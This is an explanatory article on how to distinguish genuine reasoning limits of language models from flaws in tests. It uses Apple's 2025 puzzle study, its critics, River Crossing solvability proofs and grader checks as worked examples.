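# How to tell a real reasoning limit in an AI model from a flaw in the test

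## The 2025 Apple puzzle study and the dispute it started

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by writing text one small piece at a time. Researchers test how well these models reason by giving them logic, mathematics or planning problems with known answers and counting how many they solve. When a model fails a whole class of problems, researchers may report a limit, meaning a kind of reasoning the model cannot do.

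Some of these apparent limits are real, while others are measurement artifacts, which come from how somebody built, ran or graded the test rather than from the ability being tested. For example, a zero on an algebra exam with a missing page doesn't show that the student is bad at algebra. The standard way to tell the two apart is to run a control, a version of the test that removes one possible cause of failure. If the model then succeeds, that cause probably explains the earlier failure. If it still fails, the case for a real limit is a little stronger.

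In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave some of the best models of the time puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy fell to zero past a certain size, which they called a collapse. The study set off an unusually public argument over whether this result showed a real reasoning limit or a flaw in the test.

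The study examined reasoning models, which are language models that developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Language models read and write text in tokens, each usually a short word or part of a word. Every response has an output budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may write, and the reasoning counts against it along with the answer. If a response reaches the budget, it stops there, which is called truncation. A grader who needs the complete answer will mark a truncated one wrong, even if it was correct up to that point.

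### The four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they distrusted the mathematics tests that developers usually quote. Models may have seen those problems and their solutions in training. As evidence, they noted that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, than on the 2024 exam, while models did worse. One explanation is that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. Puzzles also let researchers increase the difficulty one piece at a time without changing the rules, whereas the difficulty of competition problems is set by the people who write them. Each specific puzzle, such as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, is called an instance, and N is its size.

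Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, taking only the top disk from a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 disks have to move to the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. So each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

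In Checker Jumping, N red checkers stand in a row to the left of one empty square, and N blue checkers stand to its right. The two colors have to change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over a single checker of the other color, but it may never move back. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, because every red checker has to get past every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps, and 2N slides cover the remaining distance.

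River Crossing is a version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. N actors and their N agents want to cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. Each agent fears that rivals will poach his client, so no actor may be with another agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more. With three pairs the solution takes 11 crossings, and the number grows roughly linearly with N.

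Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks, beside an empty space for a third. The solver may move only the top block of a stack and must build a single stack that alternates blocks from the original two. This requires taking both stacks apart completely. The number of moves again grows roughly in proportion to N.

| Puzzle | What N counts | Shortest solution | Where accuracy reached or neared zero |
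|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 moves | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each color | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves | about 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor and agent pairs | roughly linear in N | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly linear in N | about 30 blocks |

The figures in the last column are approximate because the exact point differed from model to model. They also show why neither N nor the number of moves is a good measure for comparing one puzzle with another. The models solved Hanoi puzzles that required several times as many moves as the River Crossing puzzle they failed. Shojaee and colleagues accept this and say they use size mainly to track a model's behavior within one puzzle.

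### How the study ran

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with an ordinary version of the same underlying model, so a difference in their scores should come from the reasoning and the training behind it. One pair was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, with its written reasoning switched on and off. The other was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Shojaee and colleagues chose these models because their developers let outsiders read the reasoning. Where only the final answer mattered, they added two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI keeps hidden, and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

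Each prompt explained the rules, showed the notation on a small example and asked for the complete list of moves. The Claude and DeepSeek models had an output budget of 64,000 tokens and no tools, so they could not write and run a program. The researchers collected 25 responses from each model to each puzzle instance. That is enough to tell a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails, but not a success rate of zero from one of a few percent.

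A program then extracted the list of moves from each response and passed it to a simulator, which replayed the moves in order, checked each one against the rules, and compared the final position with the goal. A solution did not have to be the shortest one, but a single illegal move made it fail, so an answer with 200 correct moves and one illegal one scored the same as an answer that went wrong at the start.

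This way of grading is objective, needs no human judge, and records the exact move at which an answer first breaks a rule. It also means that "accuracy" in this study refers only to the share of responses that contained a complete, error-free list of moves.

### What the models did

Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored zero, although the collapse came at larger sizes for the models that wrote out their reasoning.

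As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Close to the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although they were still well short of the output budget. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of a built-in limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning. The drop alone does not establish such a limit, because the token count would also fall if a model had switched to a shortcut.

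The researchers also examined the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extracting every attempted solution and checking it in the simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, correct solutions tended to come late, after a run of failures. Past the collapse, the reasoning contained no correct solutions, which rules out the possibility that the model had solved the large puzzles in its reasoning and only garbled the final answer.

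Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, and with ten disks its first error often came only at around move 100. But in River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings, its answers broke a rule after about four, so the length of the answer is very unlikely to have caused the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested a likely explanation, which they did not test: larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples in training. They also put a complete solution method for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks.

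"The Illusion of Thinking" concludes from these results that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This claim is tentative, but it concerns reasoning in general and so is broader than the evidence, which is a set of failures to write out perfect move lists for four puzzles. The paper itself describes those puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

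### The dispute

Few early readers paid attention to the word "may". The paper appeared just before Apple's annual developer conference and spread quickly on the social network X. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that month on a widely quoted post in which a user declared that Apple had proved such models do not reason at all and only memorize patterns.

The replies came within days. The best known of them, dated 10 June, has an AI system as its first author: C. Opus is Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, and the human author is Alex Lawsen, who then worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. In it Opus and Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, put the collapse down mainly to the design of the experiment. Between them, the critics raised these main objections:

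- The full move lists for large Tower of Hanoi puzzles do not fit into the output budget, according to Opus and Lawsen.
- River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat for three has no solution, so no model could have passed.
- Several models did very well on Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when Opus and Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves.
- The number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty, since Tower of Hanoi needs no search and River Crossing needs a good deal.
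- Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, argued that shorter reasoning on huge puzzles can reflect good judgment about an impractical task, as The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported.
- Chan also asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that chatbot products give it.
- Apple's researchers had not tested people on the same puzzles, as the author of the VentureBeat article complained, so nobody knew whether human accuracy would fall away in the same manner.

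The paper also had defenders. On 15 June the programmer Willison (2025), in a short blog entry titled *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, linked to an essay of the same name, which argued that the critics' replies fell short. After skimming the study, it seemed to him a more thorough version of the trick questions that people had long used to expose failings in language models. Lawsen, who wrote the best-known rebuttal, then explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained errors. The Decoder noted that many people had already taken it seriously.

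Later in 2025 the Apple researchers revised their paper and added an appendix answering the main criticisms. The revised version drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It also reports new experiments, including a run of DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of words turned off, and a test that supplied the solution method for Checker Jumping as well as Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues kept their main conclusion. They replied that the collapse begins at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi and three pairs in River Crossing, well below the sizes they had removed.

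Some of the wording in that appendix is more modest than the original conclusion. "The Illusion of Thinking" now says that in River Crossing, models "may have limited capability for constraint verification and satisfaction while planning". It describes the results of the experiments with a supplied method as limits in carrying out logical steps, though the authors still suspect a "more fundamental failure mode" behind them. The narrower statements are more useful than the claim about barriers to generalizable reasoning because they give researchers something specific to test next, such as whether a model loses track of who is on which bank.

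All of these results are for models from around early 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it by working with Claude, the company's AI (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

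After that, it is hard to argue that language models cannot reason. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that a model can write out 1,023 disk moves without an error, or keep three actors away from the wrong agents. A system may be very strong at one kind of task and unreliable at another that looks far easier. The remaining question is which limits are real, for which models, and under what conditions.

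## Stating the claim and listing other explanations for the failure

"Models cannot reason" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the models, the kind of reasoning or the conditions. The first step is to rewrite it as a claim that specifies the ability, the system, the output budget and the range of difficulty.

For Tower of Hanoi, the Apple result might be restated as the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning switched on, no tools and 64,000 tokens per response, almost never writes a complete, error-free list of moves for ten disks. This is much narrower than "models cannot reason", and anyone with access to the model could check it.

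The claim has to name the tools because the same model with a code interpreter is a different system, which can write a short program that prints the moves. The range matters because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time, so saying it cannot do Tower of Hanoi would be false. The budget matters because, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, a model can go from failing a task to passing it just because it has room for a longer chain of reasoning. The ability is the hardest part to specify because a full list of moves depends on knowing the method, keeping track of the disks and writing out a thousand nearly identical lines, and a failure could come from any of these.

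It also helps to specify which responses count. Shojaee and colleagues analyzed only responses that followed the requested format. This prevents formatting errors from being mistaken for reasoning errors, but the results then describe only those responses.

### Three readings of the Apple result

"The Illusion of Thinking" makes claims that range from an "accuracy collapse" to a failure to develop "generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks" to possible fundamental barriers, and each claim needs different evidence.

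The most modest claim is that these models fail this test in this format. The experiment alone supports this claim once someone has confirmed that the puzzles have solutions, the answers fit within the token budget, and the grading is correct.

A stronger reading is that the models lack an ability, such as planning under constraints. If so, they should also fail at other puzzles that require that ability, including ones with short answers and familiar notation. They should do better on equally long puzzles that don't require it. The failure on River Crossing is therefore better evidence for this reading than the failure on Tower of Hanoi.

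The strongest reading is that this kind of model cannot do the task in principle. Establishing that takes an argument about how such models compute, because however many models from early 2025 fail, the next one might succeed. Millière and Rathkopf cite such an argument, a theoretical result about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. There are many step-by-step problems that a transformer cannot solve if it has to answer directly. But each intermediate step it writes down extends what it can compute, so even this limit holds only for a given number of written steps.

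### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced a distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The psychologist Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply it to machines too. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the verb. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently know that things fall, and may drop them just because of poor motor control.

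Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons. Researchers can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations or, where identical conditions make no sense, choose a suitable task for each. For instance, some image-recognition systems have to pick from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they give a meaningless pattern a seemingly absurd label such as "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance.

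Some readers object to saying that a machine "knows" something, so Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can pass without competence, and a very nervous student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study language models nearly always guard against mistaking good performance for competence, but neglect the opposite mistake of treating poor performance as a lack of competence.

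Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model's failure always reveals a missing ability. The cause may instead be an auxiliary factor, meaning something separate from that ability, such as an extra demand of the task, too little computation before the answer, or interference inside the network. In one experiment, a small network had already learned a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorized earlier still interfered.

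### How the form of a test can hide an ability, or replace it

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) measures how much such extra demands matter. It distinguishes demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, whereas turning the same sums into word problems changes its demands.

The researchers tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Each model faced a high-demand and a low-demand version of the same task. In the high-demand grammar test, the researchers showed the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct. In the low-demand version, instead of asking, they used the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens to calculate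 how probable each sentence was, and checked whether the grammatical one was more probable. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For number-pattern analogies and trick questions, they compared writing an answer freely with choosing from a set of answers.

Models generally did better on the low-demand versions, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick questions. One of the five model families, Pythia, mostly did not follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one model from different points in its training, and its abilities appeared earlier on the low-demand versions.

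These small models lacked the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and Hu and Frank used only one prompt for each question about language. So the size of the gaps they found is weak evidence about current systems. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) ran a similar comparison on 17 newer models, using 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, if somebody asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one.

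The probability method scored above chance in every model and did better than direct questions in the smaller ones, as Hu and Frank's results would suggest. But in some of the larger models, asking for a choice between the two sentences worked far better, and the best of them got 95.3% right. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so their probabilities for such sentences are a noisy measure. When he replaced the capitals and bold type with random symbols, the probability method lost more accuracy than the direct choice did. The least demanding test may therefore differ between small and large models.

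Making a test easier can also remove the need for the ability it was meant to measure. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models planning questions in several formats. One task was to work out which actions could ever become possible from a given starting point. Models that reasoned step by step got about 3% right when they had to write the answer themselves, compared with 69% on multiple-choice questions and 63% on yes-or-no questions.

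A score of 63% doesn't show that the models had the ability all along. Guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, so that is not much better than chance. More importantly, Huang and colleagues note that a model given a list of candidates doesn't have to find an answer itself. Multiple choice therefore doesn't test a claim about finding answers.

### When the excuses run out

Anyone who can always blame a failure on another auxiliary factor never has to admit that a model lacks an ability. The claim that the model "really" has the ability then becomes as untestable as the claim that "models cannot reason". Someone who explains a failure this way needs to name a specific factor and predict that the model will succeed when that factor is removed.

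Millière and Rathkopf propose that a task demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. People disagree about the second condition. One group of researchers shuffled the alphabet in letter analogies, found that models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a code interpreter. This reply works only if counting is not part of reasoning by analogy.

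Tower of Hanoi raises the same problem. If the claim is about working out a plan, keeping track of the disks over 1,023 moves is an auxiliary demand. If the claim is about carrying out a plan reliably, tracking them is the ability being tested. People can't settle which it is until they agree on the claim.

The software blogger Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, offered an explanation specific enough to test. He gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle and found that it soon wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and began looking for a shortcut. He argued that larger puzzles test whether a model can find a shortcut and no longer test whether it can work through the moves. This fits the drop in reasoning length near the collapse. It fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well, since that model often got a long way into the same puzzle before its first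 error. Goedecke later accepted that the best objection to his post was the early failure on the shorter puzzles.

Sometimes a fair test confirms a limit. Firestone gives the example of a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Researchers taught Nim American Sign Language rather than speech because chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This result made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

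Firestone's example for machines is a study of nine image-recognition networks, which performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The images were simple, and people and machines chose between the same two answers, so few other explanations for the failure remained.

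That study also attributed a "fundamental inability" to feedforward networks in general, meaning networks in which signals travel in only one direction. But *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. The nine networks did fail, but that was probably too little evidence for a claim about all feedforward networks.

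Researchers can also test an alternative explanation for a failure by examining a model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgments. In 32% of cases the classifier was right and the model was wrong, which suggests that the model's internal activity contained useful information that its judgment didn't reflect. On the task about which actions could ever become possible, the classifier was right only about 58% of the time, so the models may have lacked the ability itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

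### A worked example: the faux pas test

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) shows how to choose between rival explanations. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and feel. The researchers gave standard psychological tests to people and to models from 2023, running each test 15 times per model.

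One test concerned faux pas, or unintentionally hurtful remarks. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. OpenAI's GPT-4, which matched or beat people on all the other tests, did clearly worse than them on this one. The smaller open model LLaMA2-70B, generally the weakest of the three main models in the study, did better than people and made no errors in 14 of its 15 runs.

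Taken at face value, these scores suggest that LLaMA2-70B understood faux pas and GPT-4 did not. But GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 almost never gave the opposite answer. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew, and the overwhelming majority of the errors were replies that the story did not provide enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models could not infer what the speaker knew. If so, they should fail to produce the right explanation however the question is worded.
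- They could produce the right explanation but not rank it above the alternatives. If so, a question about likelihood should get several explanations, all presented as equally plausible.
- They could identify the likeliest explanation but would not commit to it. If so, a question about likelihood should get the right answer.

When the researchers then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, although it still missed the faux pas in about 9% of items. This supports the third explanation, at least for GPT-4.

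This control was flawed, however, because every story contained a faux pas, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would get a perfect score without understanding anything. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions. In one, the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know; in another, that the speaker did; and in a neutral version, it suggested neither. They tested the models and 900 more people on these stories.

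GPT-4's answers changed with the story, much as people's did, and it was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral cases. LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, but its answers to the neutral version and the one implying knowledge did not differ significantly. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one. Its earlier success may well have come from a bias towards attributing ignorance. The statistics are too weak to prove that it ignored the difference entirely, and Strachan and colleagues say only that its perfect performance "may be illusory".

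A control can cast doubt on a success as well as explain away a failure. It can also explain away only part of a failure. GPT-4 could pick the most likely explanation when asked to, but it did not commit to that explanation by default, which could matter in an ordinary conversation.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

Before running a control, it helps to list the possible causes of a failure and the results each would produce. For example, if a model had the same small chance of an error on every Tower of Hanoi move, its first error should come at about the same point with ten disks as with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate does not explain.

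Several causes can also operate in the same study, and one that explains the failures on some puzzles may not explain the rest.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible item | Every model fails, whatever the budget, and so does a program that tries all legal moves | Run such a program on every item |
| Wrong answer key or faulty grader | Capable models agree on the same "wrong" answer, or rejected answers turn out to be valid | Solve the items independently and read rejected answers |
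| No room for the answer | Responses stop at the output budget and are often correct up to that point | Count the tokens that a full answer needs, then raise the budget or shorten the answer |
| Refusal to write it all out | Responses end early, describe a method or give only part of the list | Read the responses, then ask for a program or for one stage at a time |
| Slip in execution | The method is right, but one step goes wrong, and longer answers fail more often | Record the first error and supply the algorithm |
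| Unfamiliar format | The model fails in one notation or wording and solves the same problem in another | Change the format and keep the problem the same |
| Chance | Scores change noticeably from one run to the next | Collect more responses and report the uncertainty |
| Real inability | The model keeps failing on solvable items with short answers, in several suitable formats and with budget to spare | Rule out the other explanations, then test new items that need the same ability |

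## Checking that every item can be solved and is graded correctly

A zero on a puzzle counts against a model only if the puzzle has a solution and the grader would have accepted it. Researchers can check both before they test any model, and for puzzles like Apple's this takes little work.

One valid solution proves that a puzzle is solvable. Proving that it has none is harder, because people and programs can overlook a solution. When the puzzle is small, though, a program can try every legal move from every position it reaches, and if it finds no solution, the puzzle has none.

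### An exhaustive search of River Crossing

In River Crossing, a position consists of the bank each person is on and the bank the boat is on. Six pairs are 12 people, so with the boat there are 13 things that can each be in one of two places. That makes at most 2^13 = 8,192 positions, many of which break the rules. The search works like this:

1. Start a list with the opening position, in which everyone and the boat are on the left bank.
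2. Take the next position on the list and form every possible boatload of one to three people from the boat's bank.
3. Throw out any crossing that puts an actor with another agent, in the boat or on either bank, while the actor's own agent is elsewhere.
4. Add the resulting positions to the end of the list, unless they are already on it, and note which position each one came from.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the goal appears or when no unexamined positions remain.

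If the goal appears, tracing the notes back gives a shortest solution, because the search reaches each position in the fewest possible crossings. If the list runs out first, there is no solution. Twelve people can form at most 298 different boatloads, so the program needs fewer than 2.5 million checks, which a computer can do easily. With six pairs and a three-seat boat, the list runs out before the goal appears, so that puzzle has no solution.

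A person can do the same search on paper. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, studies two older versions of the puzzle. In the jealous husbands problem, which dates from about 800 AD, no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there. This is Apple's puzzle with wives as actors and husbands as agents. In the missionaries and cannibals problem, only the numbers of each group on each bank matter. Efimova proves that a solution to either problem yields a solution to the other, so a solver can ignore names and count people. Six pairs then have only 38 legal positions, and with a three-seat boat the search reaches 17 of them, none of which is the goal.

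### Why six pairs cannot cross with three seats

The six agents don't fit in the boat together, so at some point there must be agents on both banks. Every actor then needs their own agent beside them, so both banks hold only complete pairs.

The best way to reach such a position is to send three actors over first and then their three agents. Three complete pairs and the boat are then on the far bank, and somebody has to row back. If all three agents return, the progress is lost, so one complete pair has to row back instead, leaving two pairs on the far bank. Taking a pair over again only restores the previous position.

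The only way forward is to take all the remaining agents across together and leave their actors behind. That is possible with five pairs, because three agents remain and the boat holds three, but not with six pairs, because four remain.

Crossing 7 in this solution for five pairs is the step that a sixth pair would block:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
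| 1, over | 3 actors | 2 actors, 5 agents | 3 actors |
| 2, back | 1 actor | 3 actors, 5 agents | 2 actors |
| 3, over | 2 actors | 1 actor, 5 agents | 4 actors |
| 4, back | 1 actor | 2 actors, 5 agents | 3 actors |
| 5, over | the agents of the 3 actors on the right | 2 pairs | 3 pairs |
| 6, back | 1 pair | 3 pairs | 2 pairs |
| 7, over | 3 agents | 3 actors | 2 actors, 5 agents |
| 8, back | 1 actor | 4 actors | 1 actor, 5 agents |
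| 9, over | 3 actors | 1 actor | 4 actors, 5 agents |
| 10, back | 1 actor | 2 actors | 3 actors, 5 agents |
| 11, over | 2 actors | nobody | 5 pairs |

The same argument gives the limit for a boat with two seats. If the boat has k seats, at most k − 1 pairs are across when it returns to the left bank, so the other N − (k − 1) agents must fit into k seats. This means N ≤ 2k − 1, so the limit is three pairs with two seats and five pairs with three.

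With four seats, there is no limit on the number of pairs, because the boat can take two pairs over and bring one back, gaining one pair per round trip. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) shows that this method works for any number of pairs, N, and takes 2N − 3 crossings. A puzzle with 100 pairs can therefore be proved solvable without searching through 2^201 positions.

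Spahn and Zeilberger describe a way to count the solutions of a river-crossing puzzle with linear algebra. Their matrix A has a 1 in row i and column j if a single crossing leads from position i to position j, and a 0 otherwise. The same entry of A^k is then the number of ways to get from i to j in exactly k crossings. The smallest k for which the entry for start and goal is not zero is the length of the shortest solution, and that entry is the number of solutions of that length. The puzzle with three pairs and two seats has four shortest solutions if people of the same kind are interchangeable.

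### Testing only the solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated Apple's River Crossing test without the impossible puzzles. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each setting, using slightly modified versions of Apple's prompts, with two to 100 pairs and a boat with two to four seats.

Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with a two-seat boat. It did worst with three seats and four or five pairs, where it also used the most tokens.

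Dellibarda Varela and colleagues overstate the models' ability when they conclude that River Crossing went from the models' weakest puzzle to one of their most reliable strengths, because a puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats is long but easy. Once four pairs are across, the fastest solution has to keep taking two pairs over and one pair back until nearly everyone has crossed. Spahn and Zeilberger prove that a puzzle with seven or more pairs has 361 shortest solutions. There are 19 ways to make the first five crossings and 19 ways to make the last five. The crossings in between repeat the same pattern, so going from ten pairs to 100 adds 180 crossings but no new decisions.

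Five pairs with three seats can cross in 11 moves, but the solver has to find the right order. A solver that keeps taking pairs over and back will never finish, and the step that gets it out of this loop looks like a mistake because it leaves three actors behind without their agents. So Gemini's success with 100 pairs shows that it could write out a long, regular list without error, but doesn't outweigh its failures with four and five pairs, where it had to find a plan.

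Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' explanation for these failures is partly wrong. They place five pairs at the border between small puzzles, which have few but intuitive solutions, and larger ones, which have many. They give "N>5; k=3" as an example of the larger puzzles, but those have no solutions under the rule that the same paper uses to choose its test items. Ten runs per setting are also too few to measure success rates precisely, but enough to distinguish near-certain success from frequent failure.

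### What remains of the Apple result

Shojaee and colleagues say they dropped the larger puzzles because of a shift in the puzzle's dynamics, which understates the problem, since those puzzles were impossible to solve. But their reply to the critics holds up. Scores had already fallen to zero at three pairs, and those earlier failures remain when the impossible puzzles are removed.

In their rebuttal, Opus and Lawsen also claim that models scored zero on the impossible puzzles for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but they cite no response in which a model did this. A model may just as well have submitted an illegal list of crossings. Because Apple's researchers analyzed only responses in the requested format, a plain statement that no solution exists might not have counted.

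The good results with the two-seat boat do narrow the claim. The models Apple tested failed with three pairs and two seats, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle that case, the failure was specific to particular models from early 2025, not a limit of language models in general.

Some prompts also contain the answer to a test item. To explain the notation, the River Crossing prompt lists the five crossings that a solver "should return" for two actors and two agents, which is a complete and correct solution to the two-pair puzzle in the test. The Tower of Hanoi prompt also includes a full solution for three disks. A model could pass these items by copying, so the finding that ordinary models keep up with reasoning models on the smallest puzzles rests partly on items that can't be used to distinguish the two.

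Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed the two-pair puzzle. In a sample of its reasoning reproduced in the paper, it first rejects several legal positions because it overlooks an agent who is present. It then settles on a list of moves and declares it correct, although the third crossing puts the first actor with the second agent while the first agent is on the other bank. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how often such errors happened. But a flaw in the item is unlikely to explain the failure, because the puzzle takes only five crossings and the printed prompt includes the answer. The model seems to have had real difficulty checking the rules.

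The researchers' annotation of that third crossing puts the violation on the left bank, when it happened on the right. Their verdict is still correct, but the error shows that people who check answers make mistakes too.

### When the instructions and the grader disagree

A solvable item can still be unfair if the grader applies a different standard from the one in the instructions. Opus and Lawsen point out that the Blocks World prompt told models to "find the minimum sequence of moves", while the simulator accepted any legal plan that reached the goal. A model that followed the instruction might use thousands of tokens looking for a shorter plan after finding one that would pass.

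They add that finding the shortest plan in Blocks World is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large puzzle. Finding a nearly shortest plan takes only linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of blocks. This part of the objection is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness describes the hardest arrangements of blocks. Apple's puzzles all follow one regular pattern, for which a simple method may well find the shortest plan. To find out whether the wording mattered, somebody would have to run both versions of the prompt and compare the scores.

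In the revised paper, the word "minimum" no longer appears in the prompts for Blocks World or Checker Jumping. The main text still describes the objective of Blocks World as finding the minimum number of moves, so some of the mismatch remains.

The paper also leaves unclear which wording the models received. In another of its reasoning samples, Claude is solving Tower of Hanoi with two disks and says the problem mentioned "find the minimum sequence of moves", but the printed prompt contains no such request. Claude also returns several times to a line describing the goal that seems to be missing the number of the bottom disk. Either the model misread the prompt or the prompt it received differed from the printed one. Saving the exact text sent with each request would remove this kind of doubt.

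Researchers can test a grader on answers they already know to be right or wrong. For River Crossing, the search program supplies the right ones. The grader should accept both a shortest solution and a longer legal one, and reject a copy of either with one illegal crossing. With six pairs, the program would have found no solution, so the researchers would have learned that the puzzle was unsolvable before testing any model.

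### Broken items in ordinary benchmarks

Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, have no simulator that can settle every dispute. They rely on an answer key, software tests or another AI model to grade answers, and any of these can be wrong.

In SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023, a model must repair code in response to a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests check the repair. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

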